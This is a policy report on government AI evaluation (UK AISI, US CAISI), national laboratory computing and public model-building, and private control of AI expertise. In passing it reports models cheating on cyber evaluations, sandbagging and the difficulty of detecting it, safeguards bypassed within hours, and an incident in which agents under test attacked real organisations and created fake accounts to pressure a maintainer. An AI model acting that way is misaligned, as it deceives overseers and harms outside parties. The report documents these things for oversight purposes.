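One uplift study asked people without a scientific background to write a workable plan for a virology procedure. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply a 54% success rate with models, but if only 2% had, it would imply about 9%. A government therefore needs to know the success rates as well as the ratio.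 It also needs to know whether people can carry out the plan. AISI has found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

AISI thinks its tests may generally underestimate what models can do. One model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points after AISI spent two weeks working on the tools and instructions it gave the model. AISI later found that letting agents use more computing power also changes their scores. Scores can also be too high, because a model that cheats may pass without having the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Someone therefore has to read through what the model did and decide whether to believe the score.

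### Testing Chinese models

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on nine benchmarks, or standardized tests, in five subjects. To combine the results, CAISI adapted a method for marking school exams. It gives each model *i* an ability, *θᵢ*, and each task *j* a difficulty, *δⱼ*. The model's chance of solving the task is then:

*pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(δⱼ − θᵢ))*

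CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve 20% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 78% of the time.

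By this measure, DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. Four of the benchmarks show why the estimates differ.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond: science questions, public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software repairs, public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
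| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language, private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles, mostly private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek V4 nearly matched Opus on the public tests but fell well behind on the private ones. Its developers may have trained it, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public questions, or the private tests may measure different skills. CAISI chose all its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made American models look best.

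CAISI still had a political reason to find that Chinese models trailed American ones. According to NIST, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Its superiors would presumably welcome a large American lead, but CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. AISI provides a partial check on CAISI's findings. It found that DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

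The two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on July 16, 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later, before Moonshot planned to make the model available for download. By comparison, the weapons laboratories took 14 months over each assessment.

The main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI had already given to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's true success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%.

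UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary and listed ways in which the simulation was too easy. It had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route through the network. But they established that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company by itself if told to and given a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. They had tested the American models with company safeguards switched off, which let them compare the models' abilities directly.

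CAISSI relies on outsiders for some of its tests. Its partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for governments and businesses, began in February 2025 and produced its first benchmark in October 2026. The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 models on it. The best answered about 67% correctly, and models usually answered even questions they had identified as possibly dangerous.

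The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied much of the capacity to build the test. This is a sensible way for a center with $10 million a year to get more done, but 20 months is a long time in AI. If Scale also works for companies whose models CAISI tests, the center needs enough expertise of its own to check the questions.

### Fixes before release

Testing before release is most valuable when the company can still change the model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). In 2026, Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking advice from it. AISI shares such findings with the companies.

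The GPT-5 case shows that AISI's work can change a product, but how much danger the fixes prevented is less clear. AISI cautions that when a model answers a request it should have refused, the answer may be wrong, or useless to a novice. Fixing known weaknesses also does not make a model secure, since AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

Better safeguards can make misuse take much more work. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the later model's. AISI's findings may have contributed to this kind of improvement, but the companies had also added new layers of protection themselves.

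AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced that it would withhold the model, so Anthropic's decision is not an example of an evaluator changing a company's plans. The findings were still useful because they gave other governments and security experts an account of Mythos that did not come from Anthropic.

CEPA reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, has judged that AISI does "world-leading work". Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, credits this to early political support, freedom to operate, money and talented staff. Bradley is hardly neutral, but he also doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards. AISI cannot force a company or a government to act on its results, CEPA adds, so OpenAI could have released GPT-5 without fixing anything.

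### What the national laboratories know

A university biologist can usually tell whether a model's advice about an experiment is sound, but very few people can judge its advice about designing a nuclear weapon, because the correct answers are secret. In the United States many of those people work at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. DOE laboratories also do classified work on chemical and biological threats, so they could help an evaluator decide which answers would matter to a weapons program and which are already in textbooks.

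NNSA began examining Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with NNSA and DOE laboratories on a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones. NNSA gave Anthropic warning signs that it could share without revealing secrets, and Anthropic used them to build the classifier. In early tests, it sorted 96% of the conversations correctly.

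This arrangement suits both sides, because NNSA keeps its weapons data and Anthropic does not have to hand over its users' conversations. It is also the most direct contribution the existing laboratories have made to AI evaluation. But early accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy against determined users, who may disguise what they want. And a nuclear physicist who knows exactly which answers are dangerous may know little about how to get a model to produce them, so the laboratories still need people with the skills of AISI's staff.

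### The terms of access

AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release. In May 2026 the US government signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. All these agreements are voluntary.

A month later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a decision the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes after consulting other officials.

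The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a company can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before it plans to release them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Thirty days is enough for automated tests like those on Kimi K3, but probably too short for a new uplift study with human volunteers. Under the order's terms, nothing in the section on this framework authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models.

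The order does not name CAISSI, though the agencies must consult its parent, NIST. This section of the order does not mention DOE, perhaps because the benchmarking concerns only cyberattacks. The government's main testing process is therefore not guaranteed to use the laboratories' nuclear and biological knowledge.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) act as assessors. The weapons laboratories' experience supports the objection, since even directors with decades of data must have rivals review their conclusions.

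White House officials showed the finished framework to companies in early August but did not publish it. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described some of its contents, citing people briefed on the White House meetings:

- It covers only closed models, which people can use but not download.
- It requires secure storage and detailed records of which officials have used a model.
- It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.
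- It involves officials from across the administration in the review, with no single agency in charge.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that companies could not scan or photograph the White House framework for testing AI models, so they were relying largely on memory. One person paraphrased its definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for reporting incidents publicly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that month that the White House still had not released the framework.

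Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. It is much harder to justify hiding the rules on which companies take part, who reviews their models and what happens afterwards. The private process also leaves out open models, which is a serious gap because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. By contrast, since officials told the center in June to pause its public reports, the only model assessments it has released have been of downloadable Chinese models.

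In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary commitment, this one on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. ABC News reported that by November the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were complying.

### What evaluators cannot see

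AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models. They can see that a model is good at chemistry or bad at refusing requests, but often cannot tell why. They also cannot easily check whether it was trained on questions like theirs.

Timing is another limitation. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, rather than early versions, which makes sense if the aim is to test what customers will use. But a company can use a model internally before showing it to the government, and some of the dangers arise then. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside organizations during testing. A check just before release comes too late to prevent that kind of accident, and a model that a company never releases may get no government check.

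Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind the systems themselves. One possible reason is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. AISI has shown that models can do this when told to, but by December 2025 it had not caught any doing it without being told. It can look for sandbagging in a model's answers or internal activity, but both methods became less accurate when AISI tried them on a larger model doing a more complicated task. Examining internal activity also requires much deeper access than a customer has, so evaluators need companies' help to check for sandbagging this way.

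### An accident at the British institute

On July 28, 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Staff had been giving AI agents a cybersecurity problem to solve. In 10 of 122 attempts, an agent had acted against real people or organizations on the internet without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

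In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI (2026). The incident caused no real-world harm. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, which made such an accident possible. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the behavior was more serious than AISI had expected.

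AISI exists to identify dangerous behavior and should have contained it better, but its response to the accident was more impressive. It published an account of what happened, tightened its isolation and monitoring, and investigated why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. By the end of September it had also tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, for the same behavior in simulations, and found that Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

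### A laboratory or a testing office

AISI deserves to be called a small research laboratory. It invents tests, studies the errors in its own methods and writes software that other evaluators use. CAISI, for example, ran parts of its DeepSeek evaluation on Inspect, AISI's testing software. AISI also leads a program that has raised £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The program began by funding 60 projects. AISI has about 100 employees, a third as many as Ames, one of DOE's smaller laboratories. The government has given AISI £360 million, enough for about six years at the present rate of spending.

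AISI does not have the authority of a weapons laboratory. Los Alamos can often explain why a part is failing and what would fix it, while AISI mostly measures what a finished model does. More staff would only partly close that gap, because the AI companies hold the knowledge AISI lacks.

CAISI is closer to a capable testing office than to a national laboratory. Its DeepSeek evaluation was careful and gave readers information that the developer's own figures did not. But most of its detailed public work is running benchmarks, many of which other people built, and it has much less money for original research. It may be doing better work in secret, although that cannot earn it much standing with outside scientists.

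Six months after its launch, AISI had more than 30 technical staff, on salaries capped at roughly the American level, so a larger budget could probably give CAISI a similar team within a year or two. Congress would still have to pass a law to give the center a right to see what companies are training.

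## Public computing and public models: whether laboratories should build or partner

A government that trained large models itself could learn much of what companies do not tell AISI about their methods. The national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but they have trained only small language models. For larger models, DOE has mostly relied on partnerships in which companies supply the chips, the models or both.

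### What public bodies have trained

Argonne has been developing AuroraGPT, a series of language models for science, on its Aurora supercomputer. Early in the project, TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported that Argonne was training a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Argonne National Laboratory's *AuroraGPT* describes plans for models of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. The models that Argonne has described training are much smaller. Slides by a team member, *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025), show models with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. Argonne funds the project through Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), according to a conference talk, *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025), so it began as research that the laboratory chose for itself.

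A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing a model needs:

*operations ≈ 6 × N × D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one), and *D* is the number of tokens it is trained on. AuroraGPT has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations. The table applies the same rule to other models.

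| Model | Trained by | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B | Argonne | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Mula-7B | Intel, on Aurora | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, a US start-up | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss public institutions | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

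(Mula-7B and Trinity Large have more parameters in total, but use only some of them for each token.)

Apertus shows that a public body can train a much bigger model than AuroraGPT. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, with its training data and code. Its developers reported that it came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests. If its chips ran at 30% of their rated speed and cost $2 an hour each to rent, the training run for the larger version would have cost about $12 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. But Meta had used six times as much computing on Llama 3.1 more than a year earlier.

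Argonne's presentations do not compare AuroraGPT's scores with those of company models. The best available comparison for Aurora comes from Intel, which made the machine's chips. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) compares Mula-7B, trained on Aurora, with OLMoE, a similar model that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. Mula averaged 67.0% on nine tests and OLMoE 68.5%. On the hardest test, where guessing would score about 25%, Mula scored 47.3% and OLMoE 50.5%. This is good evidence that Aurora can train a language model correctly, but Mula only roughly matches a small model from two years earlier.

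Argonne's scientists can choose between AuroraGPT and company models. In September 2025, the laboratory's service for running language models offered about 30. Four were versions of AuroraGPT, and most of the others came from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI. In February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own research problems. According to Thakur, they tried more than 2,800 problems and assessed over 15,000 responses. One scientist at Brookhaven credited an OpenAI model with deriving a new equation in statistical physics, despite "quite a few errors" along the way. The laboratories can therefore make good use of AI they did not train.

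### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The order set up the American Science and Security Platform, which is supposed to connect DOE's supercomputers, cloud computing and scientific data. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments.

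In Section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Congress had already given DOE $150 million through 2026 for laboratories and companies to create "transformational artificial intelligence models". The section also calls for "self-improving" models. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how these would work in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. A model helps scientists design an experiment, they train the model on the results, and it then helps design the next one.

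The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission began with 26 scientific challenges and now has 33. They include improving the power grid, detecting biological threats early and designing weapons faster. The companies listed on its website include NVIDIA, OpenAI, IBM, Microsoft, AMD, Amazon's cloud business, Google and Oracle.

Much of the public money may not be new. Lockwood, the storage specialist who left NERSC for Microsoft, points out that DOE's first $320 million Genesis package included $79 million for an established scientific computing program and $16 million for an existing fusion experiment. Only $70 million went to the mission's science cloud and its consortium for building models. DOE offered another $293 million in March 2026. Lockwood believes DOE took this money from its research offices' budgets, relabeled it and made the offices compete to get it back.

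According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds. The suspicion is understandable because the administration's 2027 budget request would have cut funding for the ten science laboratories by about $1.0 billion while giving DOE's AI and quantum office $1.2 billion. The two figures may overlap, since the laboratories would presumably do some of that office's work.

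Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion, Wilkinson (2026) reported in November in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would allow at most $467.8 million for Genesis work, and DOE is operating at 2026 funding levels until Congress agrees on a budget. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding". Companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, over five times the Senate's figure. Most of this is not cash, and some of it is spread over several years. For example, Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports that Microsoft's $60 million includes $40 million of cloud computing and AI credits over three years.

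After a year, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) counts 297 research projects at 369 institutions and one new supercomputer, Lux at Oak Ridge. But AMD, which makes Lux's chips, did not expect funded projects to start on it until October 2026. One project, led by Brookhaven, is supposed to simulate up to a billion power grid scenarios in a day. It is too early to say whether any of this has made American science more productive.

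The mission also has a language model in development, Genesis-Science-1, but a company is building it. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company obtains the computing power, prepares the data and trains the model, while DOE scientists supply scientific material, choose realistic tasks and judge the results. The model would be in the trillion-parameter class, far bigger than AuroraGPT, and Arcee AI promised to release it by the end of 2026 for anyone to download.

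Arcee may be a cheaper partner than the largest AI companies. It cites a Fortune headline saying that it trained four models for $20 million, less than the $30 million DOE gave its own model-building consortium. But by a rule-of-thumb estimate, the largest of Arcee's earlier models, Trinity Large, took only about a thirtieth as much computing as Llama 3.1. Success with Genesis-Science-1 would mostly show that Arcee can build a science model with the laboratories' help, since the laboratories will not have trained it.

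### How long Solstice would take

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes two computers planned for Argonne. Solstice would have 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, and Equinox would have 10,000. The department said researchers would use them to train "new frontier models" for open science. It expected Equinox in 2026 but gave no delivery date for Solstice.

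The advertised speed is misleading for this purpose. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives up to 2,200 exaflops for the two machines together, where one exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is 20 petaflops (20 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) per chip. But the chips reach this speed only with very rough arithmetic, which suits running a finished model better than training one. With the more precise 16-bit arithmetic common in training, a Blackwell chip's maximum is about 2.5 petaflops. Chips also spend time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they achieve 40% of the maximum. Solstice's useful speed would then be:

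*100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 10²⁰ operations per second*

The leading companies rarely say how much computing their latest models took. A 2025 California law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is a reasonable minimum for these models. At 10²⁰ operations per second, Solstice would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform that many. At its advertised speed, the same run would seem to take only 14 hours. Today's best models may well take ten times as much computing, which would keep Solstice busy for about 116 days.

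The next table compares DOE's machines. The figures for Lux and Equinox are based on the same assumptions as those for Solstice. The figures for Aurora are based on the 10 exaflops that Argonne's scientists sustained on nearly the whole machine while training a weather model.

| Machine | AI chips | Useful speed, exaflops | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
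| Lux, running | About 4,000 | 4 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| Aurora, running | 63,744 | 10 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| Equinox, announced | 10,000 | 10 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| Solstice, announced | 100,000 | 100 | 12 days | 116 days |

Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan, a weapons computer at Livermore, together have about 82,000 older chips. They would add roughly 23 exaflops, bringing the useful speed of DOE's largest running machines to about 37 exaflops. In October 2025, the month DOE announced Solstice, Amazon said a cluster it had built for Anthropic was already running nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Each is about a quarter as fast as a Blackwell chip, so the cluster would have a useful speed of about 133 exaflops on the same assumptions. That is more than three times the total for DOE's largest running machines and a third more than Solstice would add.

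So Solstice is large enough to train a frontier model, but a company would have far more computing left over for other work on the model. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and some runs fail. Afterwards, they need more computing to improve the model's behavior and let people use it. DOE also needs its machines for other research, and training the model would keep every other scientist off Solstice for 116 days.

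Cost would also be a problem. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, using 100,000 chips for 116 days would cost about $830 million, well over the Senate's limit for all Genesis work. DOE might pay less if a company covered part of the machine's cost, but DOE would then have to give the company time on it.

### Who gets to use the partnership machines

Lux is the clearest example of this sharing. AMD is investing in the machine alongside DOE, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs it for the department. Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a unit of eight chips. Half of that time goes to the Genesis Mission, and the other half is for paid use. AMD will use some of the paid half for its own development and testing, and offer some to other companies or public bodies. Lockwood understands that AMD pays roughly what its time costs the laboratory.

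With only half of Lux, the Genesis Mission would need about 19 months for a run of 10²⁶ operations and would have to stop all its other projects on the machine. The smallest purchase of paid time, 175,000 node-hours over six months, would run 400 nodes for 18 days. That may suit a company but is a lot for a university group.

DOE's announcement of Solstice and Equinox promises "shared computing power between government and industry". It does not say who will own the machines or what share of the time the public will get. If the public got half of Solstice, the larger frontier run would take nearly eight months instead of four.

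DOE also bought the two new Oak Ridge machines, Lux and Discovery, in different ways. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) says that DOE chose Discovery, which is larger and due later, through a competitive procurement. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described Lux as the first example of a new approach to partnerships. This approach seems quick, since DOE had Lux running within about a year. But without competing bids, outsiders can less easily tell whether the government got a good price.

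Some partnerships exchange models as well as computing time. The start-up Reflection AI will give DOE models to adapt to its own data and will use DOE's computers as part of Genesis research projects, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). When it made the agreement in May 2026, Reflection had not released a frontier model to the public. DOE may have got good terms by committing early, but it took a risk on an unproven supplier.

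The contract for any such machine should state how many hours the public gets, who has priority when both sides want it at once, and what happens if the company withdraws. Priority in an emergency would be particularly valuable to an evaluator, which might suddenly need thousands of chips to test a dangerous new model.

### The case for building

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues that the government should own and run some of the computing infrastructure, data and models, and regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities. Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* quotes much of the paper in order to attack it.

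Vanderbilt's main argument for public models is that they would give the government more control. When a government depends on a few suppliers, a company's leaders may disagree with its policies, or a fault in one product may stop many agencies from working. Public models would provide an alternative, including for secret work that needs something companies do not sell. They could also serve people whom the market neglects, such as veterans applying for benefits. And staff who build AI would be better at judging what companies offer, which is close to the Bell Report's argument for government laboratories.

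Lockwood's strongest objection is that the government could not find the staff. Vanderbilt hopes for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood replies that no such staff exist in AI and that higher pay alone would not solve the problem. Lockwood supported OpenAI's training work while at Microsoft and so has reason to take the industry's side, but has first-hand experience of both kinds of workplace.

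Lockwood also thinks Vanderbilt underestimates how much of the technology the government would have to duplicate. Most of the cost is in data centers and general models, not in the applications that would help veterans. DOE has never made its own supercomputer chips, and has worked with companies such as IBM and HPE for decades. Much of the software for training AI is open source, so the government can use and improve it.

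Even AuroraGPT was partly a partnership, because Argonne adapted the design of Meta's Llama 3 and trained the model on Intel chips. A public institution that built its own models would therefore still depend on companies, though for chips and designs instead of finished models. Building would give it some protection if a company withdrew its model, but none against a shortage of chips.

Secret work does not always require a public model either. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, one of its own supercomputers. Arcee argues that a laboratory with a downloadable model can adapt it, keep the same version for years and run it without a connection to the company that made it. This provides much of the control that Vanderbilt wants at much lower cost. But the laboratory still would not know what went into the model, and would have no guarantee that the company will release a better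 one next year.

The economic theory of public and private supply also favors partnership for most models, because the government can compare finished models before choosing one. Building makes more sense where no supplier will do the work, or where the government needs to know exactly how the model was made.

### Models for a single science

Laboratories could instead concentrate on specialized models and get their general ones from companies. The best example so far is Argonne's weather model, AERIS, which was trained on four decades of global weather records instead of text. Foreman reports that its medium-range forecasts beat those of a leading European system and were competitive with those of GenCast, a Google DeepMind model. Its forecasts also stayed stable up to 90 days ahead, though they were not necessarily accurate that far out.

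AERIS, a weather model, suited Aurora well. *AERIS* (2025) describes training runs on Aurora and on LUMI, a European public supercomputer, and AERIS reached the 10 exaflops in the table. Scientists can also check a weather model's forecasts against the weather that followed, which makes it much easier to judge than a general assistant.

CSIS gives another reason for laboratories to specialize. The laboratories have decades of unpublished data and can simulate nuclear reactions or aging materials in detail that few others can match, while AI companies are running short of good text from the internet. A laboratory's data may therefore be worth more to a partner than its computers, and DOE should take this into account when it negotiates partnerships.

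But specializing does not protect a laboratory from competition, as GenCast shows. General models may also become good enough at a science to replace the specialized ones, or to write and run them. The laboratories would then need people who can test a company's model in their field more than they need people who can train one. The Department of Energy already plans to do some of this testing, and in a fact sheet on the Genesis models it promises open tools to check their scientific validity, reliability and safety.

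### Security risks of partnerships

CSIS supports the partnerships but worries about espionage. DOE keeps its classified weapons systems on isolated networks, but AI work often takes place on less protected systems nearby. Each company or university that joins gives attackers another way in. They might steal a laboratory's data from a partner, or a company's unreleased model from a laboratory.

An attack could also cause a crisis that the attacker did not intend. Suppose a foreign group breaks into a shared system to copy an AI model. Officials who detect the intruders near nuclear research might think they are preparing to attack the weapons program, and respond much more forcefully than they would to ordinary theft. CSIS notes that this danger might deter some attackers.

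This scenario is hypothetical, and CSIS describes no actual case of it. Ordinary theft is a more certain risk. CSIS recommends checking people's identities before they can use the shared science cloud and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. It also wants the government to treat AI companies as critical infrastructure so that the companies receive more warnings about threats.

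Building models without a partner would remove some of these entry points, but a public frontier model would still be an obvious target for theft. Los Alamos has lost track of secret data even with no AI company involved.

### A smaller test of public building

The laboratories have shown that they can train small language models and good scientific models, and that their scientists find company models useful. None of these projects tests whether a laboratory could develop a frontier model. Developing one would mean keeping a much larger training run going for weeks, recovering when chips fail, and then training the model further to be useful and safe.

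Aurora could provide a better test without waiting for Solstice. At the speed AERIS reached, the whole machine could train AuroraGPT-7B in under two and a half hours and a model the size of Apertus in about a week. A language model would probably run less efficiently, and Foreman warns in the slides of unstable systems and of other users slowing down the shared storage. Intel's largest test of language-model training ran at about 90% of ideal efficiency, but it used only about a tenth of Aurora's processors, and Intel stopped training the model long before it was finished. Even if a full run took a month, it would show how many staff a laboratory needs, how often the machine stops and how the result compares with company models.

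The finished model would also be useful to AISI and CAISI. Its makers could train one copy to hide an ability, then ask evaluators to find the ability without telling them which copy has it. Evaluators can run only limited versions of this test on a company's model, because they do not know everything that went into it.

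## Ownership data and legal disputes: private control of AI expertise

Companies own their AI models, most of the computers and much of the expertise, so evaluators cannot see everything that went into a company's model. This private control is probably the hardest problem in using the national laboratories as a precedent. The US government controlled the materials, the knowledge and the market for nuclear weapons when it made its wartime laboratories permanent, but it controls none of these for AI.

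### The monopoly of 1946

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and almost every plant that could make them. Nobody could patent a nuclear weapon. Information about making weapons or nuclear fuel was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. Anyone who shared it intending to harm the country could face the death penalty.

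Companies took part from the beginning. DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge. But they worked for the government and could not sell what they made to anyone else. Congress first let companies own reactors under license in 1954, 11 years after Los Alamos was founded.

These rules gave the laboratories authority that a public AI institution would lack. A weapons designer who left Los Alamos could legally use their most valuable knowledge almost nowhere except Livermore, while an AI researcher can take nearly everything they know to a company. The government's physicists also understood American bombs better than anyone else because they had invented them. A national AI laboratory founded now would start after several companies had already built AI systems and begun selling them around the world. A company that dislikes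 an AI evaluator's findings can reply, often correctly, that it has better data.

### How much of AI is in private hands

The available figures mostly support this objection. Those for models and PhDs come from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, and those for computing come from the research group Epoch AI.

| | Industry's share | Earlier share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
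| Notable AI models | Nearly 90% (2024) | 60% (2023) | Models that Epoch AI considers important |
| AI supercomputing power | About 80% (2025) | About 40% (2019) | Some 500 machines, with perhaps 10–20% of the world total |
| First jobs of new AI PhDs | 71% (2022) | 41% (2011) | Graduates of US and Canadian computer science departments |

Each count has a bias. Epoch AI includes models that, for example, set a record or are widely cited or used, so it could easily leave out a small scientific model like AuroraGPT. The computing figures miss most of the world's machines, including any secret ones. The PhD figures cover only first jobs, and some graduates later move back to universities or into government.

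According to the AI Index, investors put $109 billion into private US AI companies in 2024, more than four times what all 17 national laboratories spent in fiscal year 2025. The $109 billion excludes what companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on their own data centers.

These figures are discouraging for a public builder, which would have to compete directly with the companies. They matter less for an evaluator that needs 25 or even 150 researchers, because 29% of new AI PhDs is a large enough group to recruit from. A public research laboratory would also not be alone outside industry, since universities still produce many of the most influential papers.

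### The order against Fable and Mythos

The government can restrict who uses a private company's AI models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

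The order was an export control, which usually restricts what a company can send abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

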